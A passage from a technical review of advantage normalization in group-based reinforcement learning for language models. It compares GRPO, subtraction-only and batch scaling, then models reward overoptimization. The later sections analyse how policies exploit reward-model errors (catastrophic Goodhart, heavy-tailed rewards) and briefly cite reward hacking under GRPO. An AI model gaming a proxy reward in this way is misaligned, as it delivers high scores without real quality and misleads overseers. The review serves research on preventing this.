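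Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, study only groups that mix right and wrong answers, because a group whose answers are all right or all wrong contributes nothing to training. For a hard prompt, a mixed group contains more right answers than usual. With a true success rate of 10% and groups of eight, the average success rate in mixed groups is 17.6%. The baseline is therefore too high, and right answers receive too little credit.

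Groups whose responses all receive the same reward contribute zero to the update, but they still count in the average. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group mean is unbiased over all groups. If training only subtracts the mean, the average update for every prompt, hard or easy, points in the correct direction and is (1 − 1/G) times its full size, where G is the number of responses per group. Replacing the zero-update groups with newly drawn prompts doesn't change this balance, since it increases every prompt's contribution by the same factor. The bias they describe exists in groups with mixed rewards, but it does not by itself make training neglect hard prompts.

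Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of prompts in training. Suppose a prompt has success rate p, and R of the G answers in its group are right. If the standard deviation is computed with divisor G, the group's push toward right answers is proportional to √(R(G − R))/G. Averaging this over random groups and dividing by p(1 − p) gives the weight that training places on raising p. This weight would be 1 if training maximized the average success rate.

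| Success rate | Mean subtracted, G = 8 | Also divided, G = 8 | Also divided, very large G | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88 | 2.61 | 10.05 | 3.88 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 2.92 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 1.86 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 0.004 |

A prompt with a 1% success rate has five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate when groups are very large, but only 1.4 times the weight with groups of eight. As the success rate p approaches zero, the weight can't exceed √(G − 1), or 2.65 for groups of eight. This is also the largest possible normalized reward when the standard deviation is computed with divisor G. Calculations that assume very large groups therefore overestimate how much dividing by the standard deviation helps the hardest prompts.

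The last column shows a different weighting, which comes from maximizing pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is right. A prompt with success rate p gets the weight k(1 − p)^(k−1). Matrenok and colleagues prove that ordinary training can reach the best policy for pass@k if it multiplies each prompt's reward by this weight, calculated at the final success rate. The pass@4 weight is large for hard prompts and close to zero for easy ones, whereas dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to both. For continuous rewards, a single multiplier per prompt is not enough to optimize the expected best of k responses, so the method has to transform each reward separately.

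Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't remove the bias within mixed groups. For every prompt with a success rate below 1/G, right answers in mixed groups get a lower normalized advantage on average than they would with the true mean and standard deviation. To compensate, they adjust the advantages using an estimate of each prompt's difficulty, and they report better results on five mathematics benchmarks. Part of the improvement could come from giving hard prompts more weight, which would help even without any bias to correct.

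This selection effect matters less for reward model scores because they rarely tie, so almost every group contributes to the update. Yang and colleagues show that the effect can return for continuous rewards if training skips groups whose rewards are too close together. Skipping those groups would limit how much normalization magnifies tiny differences, but the remaining groups would not be a representative sample of each prompt's responses.

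## Choosing whether to divide by the group's standard deviation

Subtracting the group mean is a safe default in group-based training because it removes a prompt offset that pairwise comparisons do not determine. It is harder to decide whether to also divide by the group's standard deviation, and published results conflict. In one study with a learned reward, dropping the division raised a model's win rates by several percentage points. In another, where a program marked answers right or wrong, dropping it lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

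### Three ways to scale an advantage

The simplest choice is to use r_i − mean as the advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) shows that multiplying this advantage by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size, gives the older leave-one-out method (RLOO), which compares each response with the average of the others. Subtracting the mean without dividing assumes that a point of reward is worth the same on every prompt.

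GRPO instead divides by the group's standard deviation, which assumes that differences in reward scale between prompts carry no useful information. Under that assumption, a response one standard deviation above its group's mean should get the same advantage on every prompt, whether that distance is 3 points or 0.03.

A third method subtracts the group mean but divides by one standard deviation computed over the whole batch. All prompts share this divisor, so the method makes the same assumption about prompt scales as subtraction alone and only adjusts the overall size of the updates. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that a shared constant leaves the best policy for an update unchanged, but that divisors that vary between prompts break the paper's convergence guarantee. If training includes a KL penalty, the constant matters because it changes the penalty's effective weight.

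*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of division with two groups of three rewards. The table adds batch scaling, treating the two groups as the whole batch.

| Rewards | Mean subtracted | Also divided, group's standard deviation | Also divided, batch's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −1, 0, 1 | −1.57, 0, 1.57 |
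| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | −0.05, 0, 0.05 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.16, 0, 0.16 |

Division by the group's standard deviation makes the two groups identical, while the other methods keep the tenfold difference between them.

Prompt offsets can still affect batch scaling if the divisor is computed from raw rewards. Differences between prompt means then inflate it by a factor of 1/√(1 − S), where S is the between-prompt share of reward variance. For the shares that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured, this factor is 1.2 to 1.7. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a variant of the REINFORCE++ algorithm that avoids this inflation by subtracting the group means before computing the batch's standard deviation.

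Standard REINFORCE++ subtracts the batch mean instead of the group mean, so the offsets remain in the advantages. In the earlier example with scores of 0 to 4 for prompt A and 6 to 10 for prompt B, every response to B would get a positive advantage, even the worst one. The offsets cancel on average, but they add noise to each update. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) reports that differences in difficulty between search queries dominated the advantages under this method and made training almost useless. In its experiments, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation worked best.

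### Noise in learned rewards

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain why dividing by the group's standard deviation may do harm when the reward comes from a reward model. They write each reward as r = f + ε, where f is the response's true quality and ε is an independent error. If f has standard deviation σ_f within a prompt and the error has standard deviation τ, the rewards have standard deviation √(σ_f² + τ²). Dividing by it gives every prompt's advantages the same variance, however much of it is due to error.

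Suppose τ is 0.2 on every prompt. On a prompt with σ_f = 1, error accounts for 0.04/1.04, or 4%, of the variance in rewards. If quality and error are normally distributed, the rewards put two random responses in the wrong order 6% of the time. On a prompt with σ_f = 0.1, error accounts for 0.04/0.05, or 80%, of the variance, and the order is wrong 35% of the time. Dividing by the group's standard deviation still gives both prompts equal weight.

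Under the same assumptions, we can calculate how much less the second prompt should count. The best guess of a response's true quality, relative to the mean, is its reward's distance from the mean reward multiplied by σ_f²/(σ_f² + τ²). The table shows this guess for a response whose reward is one standard deviation above the prompt's mean.

| | σ_f = 1 | σ_f = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, mean subtracted | 1.02 | 0.22 | 4.6 |
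| Advantage, also divided | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best guess of true quality, in points | 0.98 | 0.045 | 22 |
| Best guess of true quality, in units of σ_f | 0.98 | 0.45 | 2.2 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the noisy prompt too much weight, whether scores are measured in points or in each prompt's own units. Subtraction alone also gives it too much weight if points matter, but too little if every prompt should count equally in its own units.

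This argument depends on the errors being about the same size on every prompt. If the errors shrink in proportion to the true differences, they make up the same share of the variance on every prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't give extra weight to noisy prompts.

The effect of errors also depends on whether they repeat. A language-model judge may give the same response a different score each time, and such errors slow training but cancel over many updates. A reward model with fixed weights makes the same error every time it scores that response, so the policy can learn to exploit it.

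### Experiments with learned and judged rewards

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared training with and without division in two settings, both with groups of eight. In the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with scores from the Bradley-Terry reward model Athene-RM-8B, and measured win rates using GPT-4o as the judge. In the second, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

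| Reward | Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Reward model | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing win rate | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Reward model | NoveltyBench, number of distinct answers | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Right or wrong | Pass@1 on competition mathematics | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Right or wrong | Pass@128 on competition mathematics | 53.4% | 53.4% |

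They repeated the first experiment with two rewards that multiplied the reward model's score by a measure of diversity. With the first reward, not dividing by the group's standard deviation raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.3 points and the creative writing win rate by 6.6. With the second, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.5 points but lowered the creative writing win rate by 0.9.

These results fit the noise argument but don't isolate the effect of noise. Dropping the division also changes the average size of the advantages, and none of the runs controlled for that by dividing the advantages by a shared constant.

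Besides noise-free rewards, the narrow range of group standard deviations can explain the lack of an effect in mathematics. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mixed group of eight answers contains between one and seven right ones, so its standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.50 (with divisor G). Division can therefore change the relative weight of two such groups by at most a factor of about 1.5. With reward model scores, the factor has no such limit.

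Weng and colleagues controlled for the size of the advantages by multiplying them by 6 in the runs without division, which is equivalent to dividing them by 0.167 in every group. Their reward ranged from 0 to 1 and combined a language model's scores on a checklist for each prompt, the same model's overall score, and automatic checks of requirements such as length. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and each group had 16 responses.

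The runs with and without division began alike, but the run without division then improved faster and peaked higher in both training reward and IFEval, an instruction-following test. The higher training reward is partly expected, since unscaled rewards favor gains in points. The IFEval result is more informative, but it comes from a single diagnostic comparison that used a weaker judge than the main experiments.

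Two studies with more specialized rewards also favor subtraction alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models to state how certain they are, and dropping the division raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score by 0.06. Gao, Shi and colleagues dropped the division for their group-dependent rewards after finding that dividing shifted the probabilities that training converged to by up to 0.19.

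### Division as an adaptive step size

Ge and colleagues defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to choose a suitable step size for each prompt. A gradient step follows the slope at the current policy, so it can overshoot if the slope changes quickly. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes, and lower curvature allows longer steps.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the curvature of a prompt's success rate p, in a small region around the current policy, is provably at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)). Since √(p(1 − p)) is also the standard deviation of the rewards, dividing by it lengthens the steps on prompts where this limit on the curvature is smaller.

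A toy model with one adjustable number θ and success rate p = σ(θ) shows the benefit of dividing. The slope of p is p(1 − p), so small gradient steps move θ at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) without division and √(p(1 − p)) with it. Without division, reaching a 50% success rate takes 17 times as long from 1% as from 20%. With division and very large groups, the ratio falls to 6.6, so hard prompts don't lag as far behind.

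The paper proves a better convergence bound for GRPO than for subtracting the group mean alone when the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. Since the largest possible value is 0.5, many training runs should meet this condition. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question, and no interference between prompts. A better bound also does not guarantee that GRPO converges faster in practice.

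Ge and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with groups of eight, the smaller on GSM8K and the larger on the MATH problems in the last row of the table. The table shows final accuracy averaged over three random seeds.

| Model and test | Group's standard deviation | Batch's standard deviation | Mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, easy GSM8K | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
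| 1.5 billion parameters, hard GSM8K | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH levels 1–5 | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gave the best results on all three tests of the smaller model. Its lead over subtraction alone on hard GSM8K problems reached about 7 points midway through training, then shrank to 2.9. The larger model could solve 68% of its training problems at the start, and the three methods finished too close to rank. When the larger model trained on harder problems, dividing by the standard deviation finished about 6 points ahead of subtraction alone on the AMC mathematics competition, but that comparison used only one seed.

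Longer steps on some prompts also change what training maximizes. For right-or-wrong rewards and very large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group's mean alone maximizes the average success rate p, while GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. Under GRPO's objective, raising a success rate from 90% to 100% counts 3.2 times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. The difference matters when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another. If the model can reach 100% on every prompt, both objectives have the same optimum.

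Ge and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the adaptive steps without changing the objective. It divides by the group's standard deviation but samples prompts in proportion to their estimated standard deviations. The sampling cancels the division on average, so the expected update points toward a higher average success rate. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment above, it reached 87.1%. With a reward model, this method would mostly sample the prompts with the largest scales, which makes sense only if those scales are meaningful.

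The step-size argument partly applies to reward model scores. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by s multiplies both the slope and the curvature of its objective by s, so dividing by s gives a suitable step length whatever the prompt's scale. But the argument doesn't cover the step's direction. When 80% of the variance in rewards is error, a long step may not overshoot, but its direction is mostly determined by the errors.

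### Conflicting results on batch scaling

Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, 2025) reached a different ranking from Ge and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, again with groups of eight. In their curves of test accuracy during training, dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's.

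They also found that removing the standard deviation helped on easy problems and made little difference on hard ones. They attribute this to rewards on easy problems becoming nearly identical, which makes the divisor tiny and the updates enormous. But dividing by a group's own standard deviation can't produce enormous updates this way, because normalized rewards in a group of eight never exceed 2.47 in absolute value.

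Batch scaling can produce very large advantages. Liu and colleagues used batches of 1,024 responses. If all but one are right, the batch's standard deviation is 0.031, and the wrong answer's advantage is −0.875/0.031 = −28. Their text describes the experiment as a change to batch-level normalization, although the formula subtracts the group mean. The finding therefore probably shows a risk of batch scaling on nearly solved data, not of dividing by the group's standard deviation.

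While developing its reasoning model, Mistral AI compared group scaling, scaling over a minibatch (part of a batch), and no scaling. *Magistral* (2025) reports no significant difference in test performance or in how response length grew, and the company chose minibatch scaling. For right-or-wrong rewards, the divisor seems to have so small an effect that differences in model, data and learning rate can reverse the ranking of the three options.

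### What a small spread can mean

Much of the disagreement arises because a group's rewards can be close together for different reasons. If the responses are equally good and the reward model's errors cause most of the spread, dividing by the standard deviation turns those errors into full-sized advantages.

A small spread can also reflect real differences on a compressed scale. In the earlier example, the poems' scores were compressed because their annotators were noisier than those judging code. Dividing by the standard deviation would give the poems the same weight as code, which is right as long as the reward model's errors on poems are smaller too.

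With right-or-wrong rewards, a small spread usually means that the model solves a problem almost always or almost never. If the marking is exact, a rare failure or success is informative, and giving it extra weight can speed up learning. Marking errors weaken this argument for dividing by the standard deviation. If a program wrongly rejects 2% of right answers, then on a problem that the model always solves, 15% of groups of eight would contain at least one right answer marked wrong. When a group contains just one, division gives it an advantage of −2.47, the same as for a real failure.

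The spread can also depend on chance events outside the responses. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studies models that predict the probability of random outcomes. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, all the predictions in a group are close to 80%, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Raising a prediction slightly then increases the reward at a rate of 1/0.8 = 1.25 if the event happens and reduces it at a rate of 1/0.2 = 5 if it doesn't. The average effect is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, so on average training doesn't push the predictions up or down.

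Rewards also vary four times as much within the group when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, and the average push becomes proportional to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in favor of higher predictions, so training makes the model overconfident. Bereket and Leskovec show that without division the average advantage stays proportional to the correct one.

### Checks before choosing

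A developer can check how much the choice matters before training by scoring about 32 responses to each of a few hundred prompts. The developer can then sort the prompts by scale and compute, with and without division, what share of the total squared advantages comes from each part of the list. If half the prompts have a scale of 1 and half have a scale of 3, the second half supplies 90% of the total without division and 50% with it. If the shares barely differ between methods, the choice is unimportant. Gradients also depend on response length and on how certain the policy is, so measuring gradient sizes directly on a sample of prompts gives a better answer. Scales drift during training, so the measurement is worth repeating at a later checkpoint.

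The next question is whether small spreads are mostly noise. Weng and colleagues scored the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts ten times and counted how often a response's advantage changed sign. The sign changed 18.6% of the time with the language-model scores alone and 11.8% after they added the automatic checks.

Grouping such results by prompt scale would test the noise argument. If scores are normally distributed, two scorings should give opposite signs 9% of the time when noise makes up 4% of the variance, 44% when it makes up 80%, and 50% when the scores are pure noise. If sign changes are much more common on prompts with small scales, dividing by the standard deviation would amplify noise.

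Rescoring can't reveal the errors of a reward model that always gives the same score to the same response. Instead, one can train a second reward model from a different random start and correlate the two models' scores within each prompt. This misses errors that both models share, so comparing the scores with human ratings of some responses is better. If the scores agree with the ratings as well on prompts with small scales as on those with large ones, the small score differences are probably real.

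The last check is to compare all three methods in short training runs, using several seeds for each and tuning the learning rate, and any KL penalty weight, separately. Batch scaling is the control. If it performs as well as group scaling and both beat subtraction alone, the benefit probably came from the overall size of the updates, not from giving prompts equal weight. Gold rewards should be compared both in points and in per-prompt standard deviations.

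## Fitting and testing models of overoptimization with standardized scores

Many models of overoptimization start from P = X + Z, where P is the proxy reward, X is the gold reward and Z is an error. Their predictions depend on how large Z is, whether it is related to X, and how often it takes extreme values. Testing such a model requires computing Z from real scores, but subtracting raw gold scores from raw proxy scores doesn't give Z.

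### Aligning proxy and gold scores within a prompt

If both scores come from Bradley-Terry models, each has its own free offset and its own scale on every prompt. Suppose three responses to a prompt have gold scores of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy scores of 10, 13 and 13. The raw differences, proxy minus gold, are 10, 12 and 11. They mostly reflect the distance between the two models' arbitrary zero points, and the rest depends on each model's scale.

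Subtracting each model's mean for the prompt removes the offsets and leaves gold scores of −1, 0 and 1 and proxy scores of −2, 1 and 1. To put these on a common scale, one could divide each set by its own standard deviation, but this makes the error (proxy minus gold) correlate negatively with the gold score even if the proxy is gold plus independent noise. If the standardized scores have correlation ρ, the error has a covariance of ρ − 1 with the gold score. At ρ = 0.5, its correlation with gold is −0.5.

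Multiplying the centered proxy scores p by a suitable factor avoids this. With x for the centered gold scores, the factor is

c = Σx² / Σxp.

In the example, c is 2/3, the aligned proxy scores are −1.33, 0.67 and 0.67, and the errors are −0.33, 0.67 and −0.33. These errors are uncorrelated with the gold scores by construction, so the lack of correlation is not evidence that the errors are independent of the gold scores.

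A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several hundred responses per prompt from the starting policy and score them with both models.
2. Use half of the responses to estimate each prompt's two means and the factor c.
3. Apply the same means and factor to the other half and to responses from any later policy. Recentering on a later policy's own mean would erase the gain that optimization produced.
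4. Check whether the errors have the same spread at low and high gold scores, and plot their tails one prompt at a time.

Estimating a separate c for each prompt takes many responses per prompt. With 32 responses and a true correlation of 0.5, the estimated correlation can easily fall between 0.23 and 0.77. For standardized scores, c is 1 divided by this correlation, so its estimate would range from 1.3 to 4.3. Pooling errors scaled by such noisy estimates can create a long tail that no individual prompt has. With few responses, it is safer to add up the sums in the formula over all prompts and use a single c.

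On some prompts, the correlation between reward model scores and gold scores may be zero or negative. No positive scale factor can then align the scores, and the model "gold plus independent error" is wrong. These prompts should stay in the analysis as a separate group, because selection does harm on them.

### The regression formula in a pool of prompts

The simplest prediction from P = X + Z is that gold reward rises with proxy reward at the slope

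Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

For jointly normal variables, the slope is the covariance of gold and proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. If X and Z are independent, that covariance is Var(X). Gao and colleagues also prove that the formula approximately holds when the gold reward is normal and the error has any distribution within narrow bounds.

The formula applies within a single prompt, and a regression on scores pooled across prompts can give a very different slope. The table covers cases where X and Z each have a variance of 1 within every prompt, and the added differences between prompts have a variance of 2.

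| Differences between prompts | Covariance of proxy and gold | Variance of proxy | Pooled slope | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Offsets in the proxy only | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Offsets in gold only | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Prompt quality that both scores share | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Shared quality and separate proxy offsets | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

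In every row, the within-prompt slope of 0.5 determines how much selection within prompts raises the gold score. Best-of-16 raises the proxy score by 1.77 × √2 = 2.50 points and the gold score by 1.25. Someone who used the pooled slope of 0.75 would expect a gold gain of 1.87 and might mistake the shortfall for overoptimization. With the pooled slope of 0.25, they would expect 0.62 and think the proxy surprisingly robust. In the last row, the pooled slope and correlation both match the within-prompt values, although two thirds of the proxy's variance lies between prompts.

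All five slopes follow from one identity. With S for the proxy's between-prompt share,

pooled slope = (1 − S) × slope within prompts + S × slope between prompt means.

Landesberg's figures for real GPT-5 judge scores imply that the reference label rises by about 0.82 per point of judge score when prompts are pooled, but by only about 0.40 within a prompt. A forecast of best-of-n gains from the pooled regression would therefore be about twice as high as it should be.

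In real data, prompt means probably combine shared quality with separate offsets, as in the last row. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski regressed each response's score on its own human rating and on the rating of another response to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, the second rating had a positive weight for every model. Rating noise could explain part of this weight, since a second rating gives more information about how good the prompt's responses are in general. But the weight would be hard to explain if the prompt offsets were unrelated to quality.

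The straight line also depends on normally distributed gold rewards. Suppose instead that gold is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, the two are equally common, and the error is normal with a variance of 1. The expected gold reward at proxy score P is tanh(P), or 0.76 at P = 1, 0.96 at P = 2 and 0.995 at P = 3. The straight line gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5 at those scores. Gold reward levels off here because nearly all the selected answers are right, not because the proxy has failed.

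### Gold reward can fall without heavy tails

The gold reward curves that Gao and colleagues measured eventually fall. The regression formula rules this out, so at least one of its assumptions must be wrong. The obvious candidate is the assumption that the error is independent of gold reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the error depends on gold reward but averages zero at every level of it. Gold reward is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when gold reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the proxy is unreliable only for mediocre responses.

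The average gold reward of all responses above a proxy threshold is 0.74 for a threshold of 1, 0.57 for 2 and 0.32 for 4. Responses with very high proxy scores are mostly mediocre ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average tends to zero as the threshold rises, but by this calculation it tends to 1, because a normal error reaches a high threshold most easily from the top of the mediocre range. Either way, gold reward falls by more than half between thresholds of 1 and 4, although every distribution has light tails. The cause would not be visible in a histogram of the errors, but it would be if their spread were compared at different gold scores, as in step 4 above.

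### Heavy-tailed errors and catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues' main theorems are about the tails. If the starting policy's scores have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean, then for any target score and any positive KL budget, there is a policy within that budget whose average score exceeds the target.

The proof constructs such a policy. It behaves like the old policy almost all the time, but with total probability c/t it gives responses that score above a high threshold t. Because these responses score more than t, they raise the average score by at least about c. The KL divergence between the two policies is roughly (c/t) × log(1/q), where q is the old policy's probability of exceeding t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

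The table works this out for a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and c = 1.

| Threshold | Responses above it, old policy | Responses above it, new policy | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) | Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 907,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.081 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 907 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 907 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.002 | 9.1 |

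For a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, a gain of 1.5 costs at least 0.375 nats.

If gold reward is light-tailed, another theorem implies that its average gain goes to zero as the KL divergence does. The policy therefore gets a huge proxy reward and almost no extra gold reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They extend the result to language models, which choose one token at a time.

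These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow without limit under a fixed penalty.

By contrast, if error and gold are independent and light-tailed, and gold has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average gold reward without limit. The researchers find the same split between heavy and light tails when optimization only keeps responses above a proxy threshold. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward returns to its starting value if the error is independent and has a sufficiently heavier tail than gold, but it grows without limit if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential.

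The last column of the table shows a possible remedy. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio of new to old probability over the new policy's responses before taking the logarithm, so it heavily penalizes huge increases in the probability of rare responses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that a limit on this kind of divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward, for tails that fall like e^(−t^θ) with any positive θ. The theorem applies to one prompt at a time and subtracts that prompt's mean, so offsets don't affect it. Averaging the bound over prompts requires a single limit on the spread of scores that holds for every prompt.

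Best-of-n would need a very large n to produce the policies in the table. It makes a response at most n times as likely as before, and the policy in the middle row requires a factor of about 900,000. For the tails the paper covers, its bound on the gain from best-of-n grows like (log n)^(1/θ).

### What tail measurements on pooled scores can show

Kwa and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model generate 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side, and the researchers found no sign of a heavy upper tail.

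They also scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. A small reward model based on Pythia again gave roughly normal scores. Starling's scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense.

One of their tests was the Hill estimator, which averages log(score/threshold) over all scores above a threshold. If the tail falls like t^(−ν), the estimate settles near 1/ν as the threshold rises. For Starling on random tokens, it was about 0.20 at high scores, which would mean ν = 5, but it fluctuated at lower ones. The estimate depends on where zero lies. For scores of 11 and 12 and a threshold of 10, it is 0.14. Adding 10 to both the scores and the threshold lowers it to 0.07. A Bradley-Terry model's zero is arbitrary, so a Hill estimate from a limited sample means little unless it stays the same after a shift.

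Each of the 16,000 generated texts began with its own random tokens, so the texts resemble single responses to 16,000 different prompts. Their pooled scores can't show the score distribution for any one prompt, but a light upper tail in the pool rules out heavy upper tails on any sizable share of prompts. This is because the pool's tail probability is the average of the prompts' tail probabilities. If one prompt in a hundred had a certain heavy upper tail, the pool's tail would be at least a hundredth as high at every threshold, and so it would be heavy too. A heavy tail in the pool doesn't show that any single prompt has one, since offsets or unequal scales could have produced it.

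The sample size limits this evidence. If 1% of prompts had Student t scores with 3 degrees of freedom, about 160 of the 16,000 responses would come from those prompts, and there would be only a 16% chance that any of them scored above 10.

Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, and the chat model would produce it with probability about e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points. The search did not cover all sequences, so better ones may exist.

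A later experiment in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* found that training can make reward tails heavier than those of ordinary samples. The researchers used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to find token sequences that a Skywork reward model scored highly. The reward model saw only the response, so the prompt text could not create an offset. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal, and the score from a second reward model, used as a stand-in for gold reward, rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the tail was lighter and the second model's score leveled off instead of falling.

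### A tail made of prompt offsets cannot be exploited

A policy assigns probabilities to responses, and it does not control which prompts users send. Its gain is the average over prompts of

(mean score under the new policy) − (mean score under the old policy).

An offset c(x) appears in both terms and cancels. A policy could gain reward from a prompt with an extreme offset only by making that prompt more common, which it can't do. So if only the offsets are heavy-tailed, the policies in the table above that gain high reward with little KL divergence don't exist.

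Unequal prompt scales don't cancel, but they are much less dangerous than heavy tails within prompts. Assume that scores are normal within each prompt. By the earlier KL calculation, spending K nats on a prompt with scale s raises its mean score by at most s√(2K). If a policy may divide an average budget of K nats among prompts as it likes, it does best to spend in proportion to s², and the average gain is then at most

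√(2K × E s²), where E s² is the average squared scale.

If scores are normal within each prompt and the scales s have a suitable distribution, the pooled scores have exactly the Student t distribution used in the table, with E s² = 3. A budget of 0.013 nats then allows a gain of at most 0.28, compared with 1.5 if the scores within each prompt followed that t distribution. The histogram of pooled scores is the same in both cases. When scores are normal within each prompt, the possible gain goes to zero as the budget does.

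The argument fails when the optimizer can choose or influence the prompts. Filtering a dataset by raw score chooses prompts, and so does a model that writes its own practice tasks. In a long conversation, a model's early replies influence the later prompts. The argument also doesn't cover offsets that the reward model attaches to a format, as with the technical articles discussed earlier, because a policy can choose the format of its response.

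### What bounded rewards prevent

Group normalization limits each response's reward to 2.47 in groups of eight. If rare responses are given a total probability of 0.1%, they can raise the average normalized reward by at most 0.005, however extreme their raw scores. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

Bounding the reward doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization, because a bounded reward can still rank a bad response first. If we treat the average advantage as a fixed reward under an ordinary KL penalty with weight b, the best policy can raise the odds of one response relative to another by a factor of up to e^(4.95/b). This limit is about 20,000 for b = 0.5 and more than 10^53 for b = 0.04, which is too large to restrain the policy in practice.

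The experiments in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* show this happening, assuming they used GRPO's usual normalization. In one set of runs, the researchers made the proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. The order of responses stayed the same, and normalization would have capped every reward, yet gold reward collapsed under the KL penalty. With a power of 8, scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.004, 1 and 256. Their normalized values are −0.50, −0.50, −0.49 and 1.50, so only the top response gets a positive value and the other three are almost indistinguishable.

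Normalization can even cause failures by magnifying small rewards. Suppose training rewards right answers and subtracts a tiny penalty for length. When every answer in a group is wrong, only the penalty distinguishes them, so a penalty coefficient of 0.001 pushes toward short wrong answers as hard as a coefficient of 1. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) describes earlier work in which this effect made training collapse, and dropping the division by the standard deviation or skipping all-wrong groups could prevent it. *PAPO* (2026) reports reward hacking under GRPO when the reward depended only on the reasoning process, not the final answer.

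Bounding a reward can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true rewards are heavy-tailed. If training clips its profits and losses, it penalizes the agent no more for a huge loss than for one at the clipping limit.

### The square-root law in KL divergence and data

Aouad and colleagues avoid the question of tails by assuming independent, normal gold rewards with standard deviation σ. Their upper bound on the average gain, introduced earlier, is

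σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

with K for the KL budget, M for the number of comparisons and p for the share of responses relevant to a prompt.

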